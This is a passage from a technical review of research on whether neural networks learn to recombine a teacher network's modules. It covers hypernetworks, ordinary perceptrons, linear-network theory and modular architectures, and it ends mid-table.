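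The matching between student and teacher hidden units could still vary from task to task. But the module pair 1–2 gives infinitely many tasks, and there are only finitely many ways to match the units. Some matching must therefore hold for two tasks with different proportions of the modules, and by linearity it then holds for all the others. If there are only three tasks, the third code is a weighted sum of the first two, so each student unit's weights in the third task must be the same weighted sum of its weights in the first two. With randomly drawn codes, this has probability zero unless the student unit matches the same teacher unit in all three tasks.

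Finally, the proof links the groups, using the fact that pairs 1–2 and 2–3 both determine the student's version of module 2. If the order differed between these pairs, two hidden units of module 2 would need weight vectors on the same line, which the assumptions exclude. The order is therefore the same for every pair in the chain. Compositional support is also needed, because nothing determines the weights of a module that is missing from the training tasks.

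The restriction on the student's size may look like a technicality, but Schug and colleagues give a counterexample. The teacher has one hidden unit, whose weight vectors in modules 1, 2 and 3 are P, Q and R, and it trains the student on the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. A student with three hidden units could store the following:

| Student's hidden unit | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
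| First | P | Q | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | Q | R | 1 |
| Third | 0 | Q | 0 | −1 |

On the pair 1–2, the second and third units cancel and the first gives the right answer. On the pair 2–3, the first and third cancel. But suppose a task uses all three modules, and the input's products with P, Q and R are 3, 1 and −2. The teacher's single ReLU unit outputs 2, while the student outputs 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The student is correct for every weighting of the two training pairs, so more tasks of the same kind would not reveal the error. A student with surplus modules can also fit the training tasks without recovering the teacher's modules, by using a separate module for each task.

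Both theorems apply to students that have already reached zero error. They do not show that gradient descent will produce such a student, and Schug and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it will.

### Measuring whether the modules line up

To test the theory, Schug and colleagues built random teachers with six modules, 16 inputs, 16 ReLU hidden units and four outputs. Some students trained on codes that varied continuously, and others on codes in which each module was either on or off. In the on-off version, the connected and disconnected training sets each had 12 tasks, six with a single module and six with a pair. The connected set's pairs formed a ring (1–2, 2–3 and so on to 6–1). The disconnected set had every pair within modules 1 to 3 and every pair within modules 4 to 6, but none across the two groups.

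To measure module alignment, the researchers first estimated F by fitting the student's codes to the teacher's. After this translation, they found the best-matching student unit for each teacher unit, using the cosine similarity of their weights, and recorded the score of the worst-matched teacher unit. A score of 1 means linear identification. Alignment was high with connected tasks, for both kinds of code, and noticeably lower with disconnected ones. Poor fitting cannot explain the difference, because the training error was below 10⁻⁷ in every experiment.

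Students slightly larger than the teacher aligned better than students of equal size, probably because they are easier to train to near-zero error. But with on-off codes, alignment fell once students had more than eight times as many hidden units and twice as many modules as the teacher. When students had 16 or 32 times as many of both, average alignment was between 0.67 and 0.85, whether or not the researchers penalised large weights. Error on held-out combinations rose as alignment fell.

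Large students did well with continuous codes. The counterexample with three hidden units shows that perfect training scores do not guarantee this, so Schug and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours the better solutions. The harm from extra size therefore depends on both the student and the training tasks.

### Hypernetworks compared with other students

A second set of experiments used a more realistic setup, called the hyperteacher, in which the modules supply the weights of several layers. Each task switched between one and K modules fully on, and the student received only 256 examples to find a code for the task and another 256 to update its modules. Schug and colleagues trained on three-quarters of the possible combinations and held out the rest, ensuring that every module appeared in training.

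They compared four students with similar numbers of parameters. Two were hypernetworks, which output the weights of another network. The linear one adds up modules as the teacher does. The nonlinear one first passes the code through a small network, so its design does not match the teacher's. The other two, which the researchers call monolithic, have no separate modules. MAML learns one set of starting weights and adjusts all of them for each task, while ANIL shares its hidden layers across tasks and adjusts only the output layer.

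The score is the share of inputs for which the student's largest output is in the same position as the teacher's. There are eight outputs, so guessing would give about 12.5%. These are the results for a teacher with eight modules:

| Training tasks | Tested on | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two modules | training tasks | 60.0% | 61.3% | 89.9% | 96.9% |
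| Up to two modules | held-out combinations of up to two | 59.8% | 60.6% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Up to two modules | combinations of four | 59.8% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Up to two modules | all eight together | 58.6% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 33.1% |
| One module each | training tasks | 66.2% | 65.4% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| One module each | combinations of two | 56.9% | 49.2% | 30.6% | 30.5% |

Both hypernetworks were almost as accurate on held-out combinations as on the training tasks. With only four modules, the gap was wider, and the nonlinear hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 90.9%. When the researchers left one module out of training altogether and tested on tasks that used it, the hypernetworks did worse than ANIL and MAML.

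Schug and colleagues conclude that modular students generalise compositionally and monolithic ones do not. The table supports the claim about modular students better than the claim about monolithic ones. ANIL scored 60.0% on its training tasks and 59.8% on new combinations, so it lost almost nothing when the modules were recombined. It scored poorly on new combinations because it had not learned the training tasks well, and the same was true of MAML. With four modules, however, MAML fell from 68.4% to 55.4%, which looks more like a failure to recombine. ANIL and MAML are also only two monolithic designs, and Redhardt and colleagues later found that standard networks can generalise compositionally if data and model size are scaled up.

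The absolute scores probably make the students look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose each student's training settings, such as the learning rate, by its error on held-out combinations. They did this for all four students, so it does not obviously favour the hypernetworks.

### One module at a time

The last two rows of the table test the theory's prediction that practising each module separately does not prepare a student to combine them, even though the student has seen every module. Because no two modules ever share a task, the student can learn each one with its own order of hidden units. Both hypernetworks learned the single modules well but got only about 30% right on pairs, far below ANIL and MAML.

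Part of this fall could come from the change in the number of modules, because the students had not trained on any task with two. But going from two to four modules lowered the hypernetworks' scores by only about 5 and 18 points, compared with 58 and 65 points here. Another experiment avoids this problem by including some pairs, along with all eight single modules, in both of its training sets. The pairs in one set linked all the modules, while each pair in the other set stayed within one of two groups of four. The ten test pairs, which appeared in neither training set, each combined a module from one group with a module from the other.

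For this comparison, Schug and colleagues measured linear decodability by training a linear map to predict the teacher's task code from the student's inferred code, then testing it on the held-out pairs. R² was close to 1 when the tasks were connected and dropped sharply when they were not. The nonlinear hypernetwork showed the same pattern, which surprised the researchers because its design does not require its codes to be a linear function of the teacher's.

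*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reports a result that looks similar. A hypernetwork learned transformations of one-dimensional patterns, such as mirroring and filling, one at a time, but produced almost no fully correct answers when a task required one transformation after another. These modules are applied in sequence, not added together as weights, so mismatched hidden units may not be the cause.

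### More modules, less data

The first theorem covers tasks with any number of modules, but the nonlinear hypernetwork's score fell from 96% on combinations of up to two modules to 33% on all eight. Schug and colleagues found this drop even in students whose codes showed linear identification, so missing modules probably don't fully explain it. In preliminary experiments, giving the student more gradient steps to find its code helped somewhat, which suggests that the right code often existed but the search stopped too early to find it. Training on larger combinations, of up to four modules, helped much more, and the two hypernetworks then scored 88.2% and 84.4% on all eight.

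Accuracy also fell when the student had fewer than 256 examples per task. The number of training tasks needed to reach 90% accuracy on held-out combinations grew unfavourably with the number of modules, although the theorem requires only a few tasks per module. The theorem assumes a student with perfect training scores, whereas a real student has to reach them by gradient descent on limited examples. However, the researchers could hold out a larger share of the combinations before accuracy fell when the teacher had more modules.

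As in the earlier experiments, making the student larger than the teacher helped only up to a point. Training needed some surplus modules and hidden units to work, but accuracy on held-out combinations declined when there were too many. The successful hypernetworks in the table had four times as many of each as the teacher.

### Two grid worlds

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had ensured that the student could represent the teacher's rule. Schug and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in two small simulated worlds where tasks have parts but no teacher network adds weight matrices together.

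In the first, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and collects objects in eight colours. Each task adds together up to three of eight preference modules to set a hidden reward for each colour. But the best route depends on these rewards in a complicated way, because the agent has to plan around walls and other objects. The student sees examples of optimal behaviour and has to predict the future reward from each possible action when the objects and the agent are in new places.

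The hypernetworks predicted these values more accurately than ANIL and MAML on held-out combinations. Their error rose significantly when one preference module was missing from training. It also rose when the training tasks kept the modules in two separate groups, even though the number of combinations was similar. Both conditions from the theory therefore mattered in a setting the theorems do not cover.

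The second world uses 11 × 11 mazes. A goal combines one of five mazes, one of five target objects, one of two actions to perform on the object and one of four quadrants where the object lies, which makes 200 possible goals. The student sees one demonstration of a goal and then has to choose the best actions when the agent and objects are in new positions. Schug and colleagues held out a quarter of the goals, and the hypernetworks again did better on them than ANIL and MAML. When the researchers removed one quadrant from training entirely, the hypernetworks lost more accuracy than the other two students. The researchers take this as a sign that the hypernetworks' advantage came from using the structure of the goals.

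Larger students did no worse in either world, within the range the researchers could test. For the preferences, this agrees with the earlier results because the codes vary continuously. Accuracy also stayed fairly stable in the mazes, even though they have a fixed set of separate goals, like the on-off tasks on which very large students had done badly.

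## Whether larger ordinary networks learn to recombine a teacher's modules

A hypernetwork has an advantage with these teachers because it stores and combines modules much as they do. Redhardt and colleagues removed this advantage by using a multilayer perceptron as the student. This is an ordinary network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with no separate place for modules. It receives the input and a description of the task as a single list of numbers, and has to learn how the description should change the way it processes the input.

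The standard student has four hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and about 3.2 million weights, compared with about 4,600 for a teacher with 16 modules. The student therefore has ample capacity to memorise its training tasks. If extra size encouraged memorising, a student this large should do badly on new combinations of modules.

### The task family

Redhardt and colleagues define a compositional task family broadly, as one in which a short rule turns each task code z into a function. For example, the code could list the objects in a scene and the rule could render the image, or the code could specify a set of rewards and the rule could compute the best behaviour.

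Most of the experiments use a hyperteacher with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. As before, the code z sets how much of each module goes into the hidden weights W(z), and all tasks share the same output weights. Each module also adds a constant to every hidden unit. Each module in use has a strength from 0.5 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, and the others have a strength of zero.

With 16 modules, there are 16 × 15 × 14 / 6 = 560 ways to choose three. The family also contains 120 pairs and 16 single modules, which makes 696 combinations. Each triple allows 6³ = 216 settings of the strengths, so the triples alone give 120,960 different codes.

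### Six ways to describe a task

The perceptron needs a description of the task as part of its input because, unlike the hypernetworks, it cannot find a code by gradient descent. Redhardt and colleagues tried six kinds of description. The simplest is the code z itself. Two others, a random rotation of z that is fixed for all tasks and an instruction in words, are also linear, meaning that a weighted sum can recover each module's strength.

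The remaining three descriptions are harder to read. One passes z through a fixed nonlinear network that loses no information. Another, the interval shuffle, cuts the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and rearranges them. With four intervals, the third might move to fourth place and the fourth to second, so a strength of 0.7 would become 0.95 and 0.8 would become 0.3. The last, called few-shot, contains no code, only example inputs with the teacher's answers.

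The researchers scored the student's answers ŷ on held-out combinations against the correct answers y:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average correct answer. A student that always gave the average would score 0. At 0.95, the squared error is 5% of the variance in the answers.

The table gives results for 16 modules combined up to three at a time. The middle columns show how well a linear map recovers the module strengths on held-out combinations (linear decodability, measured by R²), first from the description and then from the student's third hidden layer.

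| Description of the task | Decodability from the description | Decodability from the third hidden layer | R² of the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code z | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rotated code | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Few-shot | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

An ordinary network can recombine modules even though it has no built-in place to store them. A random rotation of the code worked just as well as a description that lists the modules separately, although some researchers have argued that language helps networks learn by breaking tasks into parts. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that any description works if it preserves the information in the code, but some nonlinear ones required a larger student.

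Nonlinear descriptions reduced accuracy more in the grid world where an agent collects coloured objects according to hidden preferences. With 16 preference modules combined up to three at a time, accuracy on held-out combinations was 92% for all three linear descriptions, 82% with the invertible network and 84% with the interval shuffle. The researchers could not test few-shot descriptions there because the input would have been too large.

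### More tasks and larger students

Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks by adding modules to the teacher, letting tasks combine more modules, or holding out a smaller share of the combinations. All three changes improved the student's answers on held-out combinations.

The larger the family of combinations, the larger the share that can be held out while still leaving a student enough to train on. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, there are 696 combinations, and holding out 99% of them leaves seven for training. Seven tasks are too few to link all 16 modules, because the first covers at most three and each later one, which must share a module with an earlier task, adds at most two, for a total of 15. With 32 modules combined up to six at a time, the remaining 1% still contains more than 11,000 combinations.

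The researchers counted an R² above 0.95 as success and found that the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of tasks in the family. They take this as evidence that compositional generalisation in their strict sense is achievable. The evidence is suggestive, but they tested too few family sizes to establish a rate of growth. Their definition also covers every network with the lowest possible training error, but they tested only the networks that training produced.

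Given enough training tasks, larger students did better with all the task descriptions, whether they had wider layers or more layers. Evidently, a network can have enough capacity to memorise its training tasks without doing so.

More training tasks also helped with other kinds of student and teacher. A small transformer followed the same pattern and needed fewer training tasks than the perceptron. Giving the teacher three hidden layers instead of one made the tasks noticeably harder, but training on more of them still helped. In the grid world, more tasks and larger students both helped.

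### Missing and rare modules

Redhardt and colleagues built their random training sets by drawing combinations until every module appeared and shared modules linked all the tasks. The good results above depend on these conditions. In a separate experiment with 16 modules combined up to three at a time, they built training sets with specific flaws.

Leaving one module out of training lowered R² on held-out combinations, as did splitting the modules into two groups that never shared a task. Both also mattered for hypernetworks, so extra capacity and a different design did not remove their effect.

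Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules appeared in only about one training task each, even though the training set met both conditions. By comparison, each module belongs to 121 of the 696 combinations: itself alone, 15 pairs and 105 triples. Performance did not drop when a few modules were especially common and every training task contained at least one of them, so uneven frequency is harmless as long as no module becomes too rare.

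Redhardt and colleagues' explanation is that if a module appears in only one training task, the student can store that task as an exception using a small, fixed amount of capacity, and has little to gain from learning how the module combines with others. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* similarly treats shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that holds only in its training data, as one result of gaps in module coverage. The total number of tasks is therefore a poor guide for designing training data if most tasks reuse the same modules.

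### Two teachers with the same training data

When the training tasks fall into separate groups, no student design can guarantee success. In the earlier example with six modules, a hypernetwork fitted all its training tasks but output 1 instead of 3 on a task that combined modules 1 and 6. If that hypernetwork were used as a teacher, it would produce the same training data as the original teacher. The data therefore cannot show which teacher produced them, and any output a student gives for modules 1 and 6 will be wrong for at least one of the two.

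Redhardt and colleagues use this argument to extend the connected-support requirement from hypernetworks to every kind of student. More examples of the same training tasks would not help, because the two teachers give the same outputs on those as well.

In that example, the rival teacher swaps two of the original's hidden units, which have equal output weights. The 2025 hyperteacher has 16 outputs, so each hidden unit has its own list of 16 output weights, and a swap would normally change the answers on training tasks. A rival can avoid this by having twice as many hidden units, with one set for modules 1 to 3 and another for modules 4 to 6, both using the original output weights. On a task that uses modules from only one group, the other set has zero input weights and outputs nothing, so the rival's answers match the original's.

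The two teachers differ when a task combines modules from different groups, because the original adds the modules' weights before applying the ReLU, while the rival applies the ReLU in separate units and then adds their outputs. In the earlier example with weighted sums of 3 and −2, the original would output 1 and the rival 3.

A student might still match the right teacher by chance, or because training happens to be biased towards the smaller one. The drop in R² on disconnected tasks suggests that perceptrons have no such bias, or one too weak to lead them to the right teacher. The argument also assumes that the description of a new task only identifies its modules. Few-shot examples contain some of the new task's correct answers, which could in principle reveal the right teacher.

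### A compact solution exists

A perceptron that memorised each combination separately would soon run out of units. Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of combinations of up to three from 696 to 5,488, almost eight times as many. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a much smaller solution exists. If the entries of the modules and the total strength in the code stay within fixed limits, a ReLU perceptron can imitate a hyperteacher to within an error of ε on every output, with a number of neurons of order

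1/√ε + M

Doubling the number of modules M therefore at most doubles the number of neurons.

The proof builds the network directly:

1. The first layer computes the combined weights W(z). Each is a sum of module strengths multiplied by fixed numbers, which a layer of a perceptron can compute exactly.
2. The next layers multiply each combined weight by the matching input. A ReLU network has no multiplication, but it can use the identity ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4. For 0.6 × 0.5, this gives (1.21 − 0.01)/4 = 0.3.
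3. To compute the squares, the network approximates the curve with short straight lines, each of which needs about one ReLU unit. With n equal pieces between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so ten times as many pieces make the result 100 times more accurate.
4. The last layers add up the products, apply the ReLU and multiply by the output weights.

The network makes this saving by combining the modules before it multiplies anything, so a teacher with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units requires 256 multiplications whether it has 16 modules or 1,600. For a teacher with several layers, the network repeats the procedure for each layer and copies the code from one layer to the next, which takes M neurons each time.

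The proof does not show that gradient descent will find this network or a similar one. Many other settings of the weights fit the same training tasks, including some that memorise them. Redhardt and colleagues do not establish when training would reach the general solution, but they point to earlier theoretical work on the tendency of smaller networks towards simple solutions.

Their experiments show that students can fail even when a compact solution exists. That solution depends only on the teacher, so it still exists when the training tasks are disconnected or leave out a module, and students failed in both cases. The students that succeeded probably did not use the construction in the proof. It needs 512 squares for the standard teacher, and a layer of 1,024 units can approximate each square with only two straight pieces. A trained student presumably finds an approximation that needs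 fewer units.

### Reading the task from the hidden layers

The theorem would apply most directly if a student first translated its task description into something close to the code z. To test whether students do this, Redhardt and colleagues fitted a linear map from hidden activations to module strengths on the training tasks, then applied it to held-out combinations. The results in the earlier table support the idea. A linear map from the few-shot examples themselves recovered almost nothing useful (R² = −0.23), but one from the student's third hidden layer reached an R² of 0.90.

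In the grid world, decodability was higher in the second layer than in the first for nonlinear descriptions, and lower for linear ones. The researchers infer that the first layer turns a nonlinear description into a linear one.

Decodability also tracked success closely. They varied the share of combinations held out for teachers with eight modules and compared decodability with the R² of the student's answers. A linear fit explained 94% to 100% of the variation in success, depending on how many modules the tasks combined. When they varied the student's size instead, the fit explained 84% to 93%, depending on the task description. They report a similar but looser relationship in image-generation models.

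The most informative case is the student that receives z itself, because the task information is then perfectly readable at the input. In students that failed on new combinations, the deeper layers had lost this information. Receiving a clean description of the task is therefore not enough, because the student also has to preserve it while processing the input.

Some of the first correlation may arise because the decoder learns only from the training tasks, so when nearly all combinations are held out, it has as little to learn from as the student does. The comparison across student sizes avoids this problem because the training tasks stay the same. Even so, a larger student might both solve more tasks and preserve more information without one causing the other. High decodability also shows only that the student represents which modules are in use, not that it has recovered their weight matrices.

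A second theorem in the same paper applies when the student is correct with probability above 1 − δ, averaged over tasks and inputs, and any two different tasks have the same answer on less than a fraction 1 − 2√δ of the inputs. Some decoder can then recover the code from the task description with probability at least 1 − √δ.

For example, if a student is right 99% of the time, δ is 0.01. Fewer than 10% of its tasks can have an accuracy below 90%, or its average would fall below 99%. If two of the remaining tasks had the same description, the student would give the same answers for both. Since these answers would be right at least 90% of the time on each task, the two tasks would agree on at least 80% of inputs. The assumption rules this out, so each of these tasks has its own description, and a decoder could look up the code.

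The theorem is weaker than the experimental finding. It concerns the description given to the student, not the student's hidden layers, and it allows the decoder to be a huge lookup table instead of a linear map. If the description is z itself, the conclusion is trivial. Experiments have found linear codes inside successful students, but this result still has no proof.

### Why the earlier study found the opposite

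Schug and colleagues found that students without modules failed and that very large students did worse. The 2025 experiments seem to contradict both findings, but they differ from the earlier ones in several ways.

| | Schug and colleagues | Redhardt and colleagues | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without modules | ANIL and MAML, with three hidden layers of 512 and 368 units | Perceptrons, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and a transformer | Neither study compares ANIL or MAML with a perceptron |
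| Task information | 256 examples, from which the student adjusts some or all of its weights | A code or examples as part of the input | Perceptrons succeeded with codes and with examples |
| Teacher | Modules fully on or off, in several layers | Modules with six possible strengths, usually in one layer | Perceptrons followed the same pattern with a deeper teacher; no test with on-off modules |
| Data | 256 more examples per task for learning what tasks share | New inputs throughout training | Fewer examples hurt the earlier students |
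| Extra size | More modules and hidden units in a hypernetwork | More or wider layers in a perceptron | Each study varies size only in its own kind of student |

The students' designs probably explain much of the first conflict, since ANIL and MAML had scored poorly even on their training tasks. ANIL uses the same hidden units in the same way for every task, whereas a perceptron receives the task description in its first layer, so the description can change how every hidden unit responds to the input. MAML can change all its weights, but it had only ten gradient steps to do so.

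Having to infer the task from examples does not seem to be the obstacle, since the perceptron with few-shot descriptions reached an R² of 0.97. But it took in all the examples at once and did not adjust its weights to fit them. Nobody has shown whether ANIL or MAML would succeed if they were larger, or if they received the teacher's code. The 2025 results refute the broader claim that a network needs built-in modules to recombine a hyperteacher's parts.

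The conflicting results on size are harder to reconcile. In the experiment where Schug and colleagues measured module alignment, the largest students had 192 modules for only 12 on-off tasks, so they could have used a separate module for each task. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger size helped only when there was enough data, which would make memorising harder. However, large hypernetworks also lost accuracy in the earlier hyperteacher experiments, where the training set contained three-quarters of all combinations, so a shortage of tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

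It may also matter that the hypernetwork learns its own codes. With surplus modules, it can learn an unrelated code for each task, whereas for a perceptron that receives z, the input shows which tasks share a module. But perceptrons given few-shot descriptions also have to infer what the tasks share, and they too improved with size. A third possible explanation is how the strengths of the modules vary. Large hypernetworks did well when strengths varied continuously, and the six levels in the 2025 experiments are closer to that than to on-off modules. Giving an oversized hypernetwork the teacher's codes and training perceptrons of different sizes on on-off modules would help to separate these explanations, but neither study includes these experiments.

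## Whether building modules into the student helps

A large enough ordinary network can learn to recombine a hyperteacher's modules if it trains on enough tasks. Built-in modules might still help a student learn from less data, or keep it from relying on patterns that do not carry over to new combinations. Researchers have tested this by planting a known structure in the data and comparing students with different designs. Dividing a student into modules often helped only slightly, and sometimes made it perform worse, unless the researchers also steered each module towards the right part of the task.

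### A rule and a shortcut

*On the specialization of neural modules*, a 2023 study by Devon Jarvis and colleagues, uses data that a student can fit in two ways. In a small example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. The input gives the object's size, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1, and its position, coded as eight numbers with only one of them nonzero. The student outputs three left or right turns, each of which copies one of the three features, and a memorised behaviour that is different for every object.

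The turns follow a rule that holds for any object. A student could learn this rule from a few objects and apply it to the rest, or it could memorise the three turns for each position. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first works for new objects.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation in terms of rank, which here is the largest number of examples that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The full dataset has rank 8 because every object has its own position. The features and turns alone have rank 3, so a student that learned them separately would need only three independent examples. Three objects chosen at random are independent 57% of the time. Four include three independent ones 91% of the time, and five always do. To generalise systematically, a student has to find this lower-rank part of the problem and learn it separately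 from the rest.

The researchers trained simple networks on three of the eight objects. Networks that received only the features and output only turns were also right about the other five. Networks that also received the position did not generalise, even when they had no memorised behaviours to learn.

### Why an ordinary network mixes the two

To explain this result, Jarvis and colleagues used deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no activation function. These networks can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, but their learning is nonlinear because the weights of the two layers multiply each other. The equations that describe this learning can be solved exactly.

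The solution uses singular value decomposition, which splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. Its singular value λ measures how strongly the two patterns vary together, and δ measures how much the input pattern varies by itself. If the student starts with small random weights, its own strength π in each mode after training time t is

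π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λt/τ)]

where π₀ is the initial strength and τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at λ/δ. Modes with larger singular values rise earlier.

Suppose the nonzero number is 2 in both the position code and the code for the memorised behaviour. The modes that carry the turns then have a singular value of 1.5, and those that only tell individual objects apart have 0.5, so the turns are learned first. This need not favour the general rule, because the input pattern in a turn's mode combines a feature, such as large size, with the individual positions of all the objects that share it. A dense network, in which all inputs and outputs share one hidden layer, learns the whole pattern at once.

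After training on all eight objects, the feature supplies two-thirds of each turn and the position supplies the other third. The weight on a feature receives updates from every object, while the weight on a position receives them from only one. With n features and a single position code whose nonzero entry is r, the feature's share is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + r²)

which here is 8/(8 + 4). The network could have given the position no weight, but gradient descent from small starting weights does not lead there. Jarvis and colleagues prove that a dense network of this kind can never learn a fully systematic mapping for any dataset in their family.

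In the proof, any reliance on the position, however slight, counts as failure. With ten features, the position's share falls from a third to 0.4%. The same equations give the error on new objects. If a training set of N objects is balanced, so that the features are uncorrelated, the network's turns for a new object have the right direction but only N/(N + 4) of the right size, which is half after four training objects and 96% after 100. With enough varied data, a dense network can therefore come close to being systematic, though never exactly so. This fits the success of ordinary networks in the larger hyperteacher experiments. Those experiments also gave the student no separate label for each combination.

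### What a modular network needs

Jarvis and colleagues then split the network into two modules with separate hidden layers, one for the turns and one for the memorised behaviours. The behaviours no longer affected how the turn module learned. However, both modules still received the full input, and according to the equations, the position still accounts for one third of each turn at the end of training.

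The turn module became fully systematic only when it received just the features and the other module received just the position. If the turn module was assigned some of the memorised behaviours, it again behaved like a dense network.

The researchers conclude that modular architectures are necessary for systematic generalisation, but their results support only the narrower claim that removing misleading input helps. The successful turn module is itself a small dense network that doesn't receive that input, and an undivided student trained only on features and turns would do just as well. The researchers knew what to remove because they had built the dataset, and they leave open how a network could discover the right split.

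An experiment with images suggests that a partial split can sometimes be enough. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side, and convolutional networks had to identify each digit separately and also choose the whole number from 1,000 options. In a single network, the error on separate digits could not settle until the error on whole numbers had fallen. A network with two parallel branches, each with half as many filters, brought the error on separate digits close to zero on both training and test images. The split was partial because the branches had separate outputs but both received the whole image. It may have been enough because the image contains no ready-made code for the whole number.

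### Sine waves along hidden directions

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* asks whether modules reduce the amount of training data a student needs. Boopathy and colleagues built a teacher from k modules, each of which responds to the input x along a single direction uᵢ:

y = (1/√k) [f₁(u₁·x) + f₂(u₂·x) + … + f_k(u_k·x)]

Each function fᵢ is a sum of sine waves with random amplitudes, frequencies and phases. Every module contributes to every answer, as in a committee machine, so this task tests generalisation to new inputs, not to held-out combinations of modules.

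The input has m numbers, and a student that does not use the modular structure has to learn a function over an m-dimensional space. To predict how much data this takes, Boopathy and colleagues treat the network as a weighted sum of random features. If it has p parameters and a larger number n of examples, its expected error on new inputs is

error = c · (p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵐ) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

where c is the variance of the teacher's answers and Ω describes how quickly the problem grows with m. The middle factor is the share of the variance that p parameters cannot capture. The researchers' experiments gave Ω ≈ 1.57, so with 1,000 parameters this share is about 6% for two input dimensions and 89% for nine. The number of examples needed for a given error grows exponentially with m.

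In a modular student, each module receives only a projection of the input onto one direction. The exponent then contains Ω¹ instead of Ωᵐ, and the share that a student with 1,000 parameters fails to capture stays at about 1% however many dimensions the input has. Boopathy and colleagues therefore predict that the amount of data a modular student needs does not depend on m.

That prediction is somewhat too strong even within the theory. It applies when there are more examples than parameters, and the proof assumes more parameters than input dimensions, so the number of examples must still grow at least in proportion to m, though this is far slower than exponential growth. More seriously, the theory treats the output as a linear function of the modules' directions. The output of a real network is not linear in them, and finding the directions may be the hardest part.

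### Choosing the modules' first weights

When Boopathy and colleagues trained an ordinary modular network on the sine task, it needed more examples than a non-modular one. They blame the difficulty of training modular networks, and developed a method that points the modules in useful directions before the main training begins:

1. Start a module with a random direction, and calculate how similar the training inputs look along it.
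2. Calculate how large the module's other weights would have to be to fit the training answers exactly. The sum of their squares is yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the answers and K is the table of similarities.
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to make this number smaller.
4. Repeat from new random directions for the other modules, then train the whole network on the task as usual.

Two training examples show why large weights are a bad sign. Suppose their answers are 1 and −1. If the inputs have a similarity of 0.9 along the chosen direction, the sum in step 2 is 20, because the module has to produce opposite answers from nearly equal inputs. If the similarity is 0.1, the sum is only 2.2. A good direction puts inputs close together when their answers are close. In the sine task, the calculation also accounts for the part of the answer that other modules produce.

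The directions were already close to the teacher's before the main training started, but freezing them at that point made the results much worse. On tasks with many dimensions, the method did nearly as well as giving the student the true directions.

Boopathy and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version of the sine task, in which each module responds to the input's distance from a point. In a third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, the input is several small photographs, and the student must classify each into one of ten classes. The table gives results for the nonlinear sine task with five modules and for Compositional CIFAR-10 with six photographs.

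| Task and measure | Non-modular student | Ordinary modular student | Modular student with chosen first weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves along directions, examples needed | fewer than the ordinary modular student | most | fewest |
| Sine waves by distance, test error | 1.302 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| Photographs, standard test, accuracy | 42.92% | 45.66% | 50.49% |
| Photographs, new combinations of classes only, accuracy | 42.56% | 45.26% | 49.90% |

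In the first row, Boopathy and colleagues counted the examples a student needed to reach a test error of 1.5. A student that always outputs zero would do better, with an error equal to the variance of the answers, which they estimated at 1.15. The first row therefore shows when students stop making very large errors, but gives little evidence of how much data they need to learn the function well. In the second row, both modular students clearly beat the non-modular one. The gap between the two modular students could be chance, since it is about the size of its standard error over five runs.

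The photographs provide a real test of held-out combinations. For the last row, no combination of six classes in the test set had appeared in training. In the standard test, about 63% of the combinations would have appeared, since there are a million possible combinations and the students trained on a million examples. Accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower when every combination was new. The non-modular student lost only 0.36 points, so it had little trouble with recombination itself. Like ANIL in the earlier hyperteacher experiments, it did worse mainly because it had not learned the basic task as well.

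The modular students had another advantage. All their modules shared the same weights after the first layer, which suits the task because the same classifier works for every photograph. A non-modular student has to learn to recognise a cat separately in each of the six places. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from having modules and how much from sharing weights.

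Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved students needed more data as the number of dimensions grew. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

### Modules that go unused

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 networks to see whether a student's modules match the rules behind its data. Their teachers had between two and 32 rules. In the simplest version, each input contains two random vectors, x₁ and x₂, and a code c that identifies the rule. The correct output is αx₁ + βx₂, where each rule has its own values of α and β.

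They compared four kinds of student:

- A monolithic student was a single network that received the vectors and the code.
- A modular student had one module per rule, and decided how much each module should contribute from both the vectors and the code.
- A second modular student made this decision from the code alone, so the vectors could not mislead it.
- In the last student, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

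Two failures can occur when a student has to assign the rules itself. Collapse means that some modules do little or no work while others handle several rules. Poor specialisation means that the modules do not divide the rules cleanly among themselves. With R equally common rules and R modules, Mittal and colleagues measured them by

collapse = 1 − R × (the share of work done by the least-used module)

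lack of specialisation = 1 − I/log R

where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, a measure of how well the rule in use predicts which module is active. Both scores are 0 in the ideal case. With four rules, the measures can come apart:

| How the student uses its four modules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
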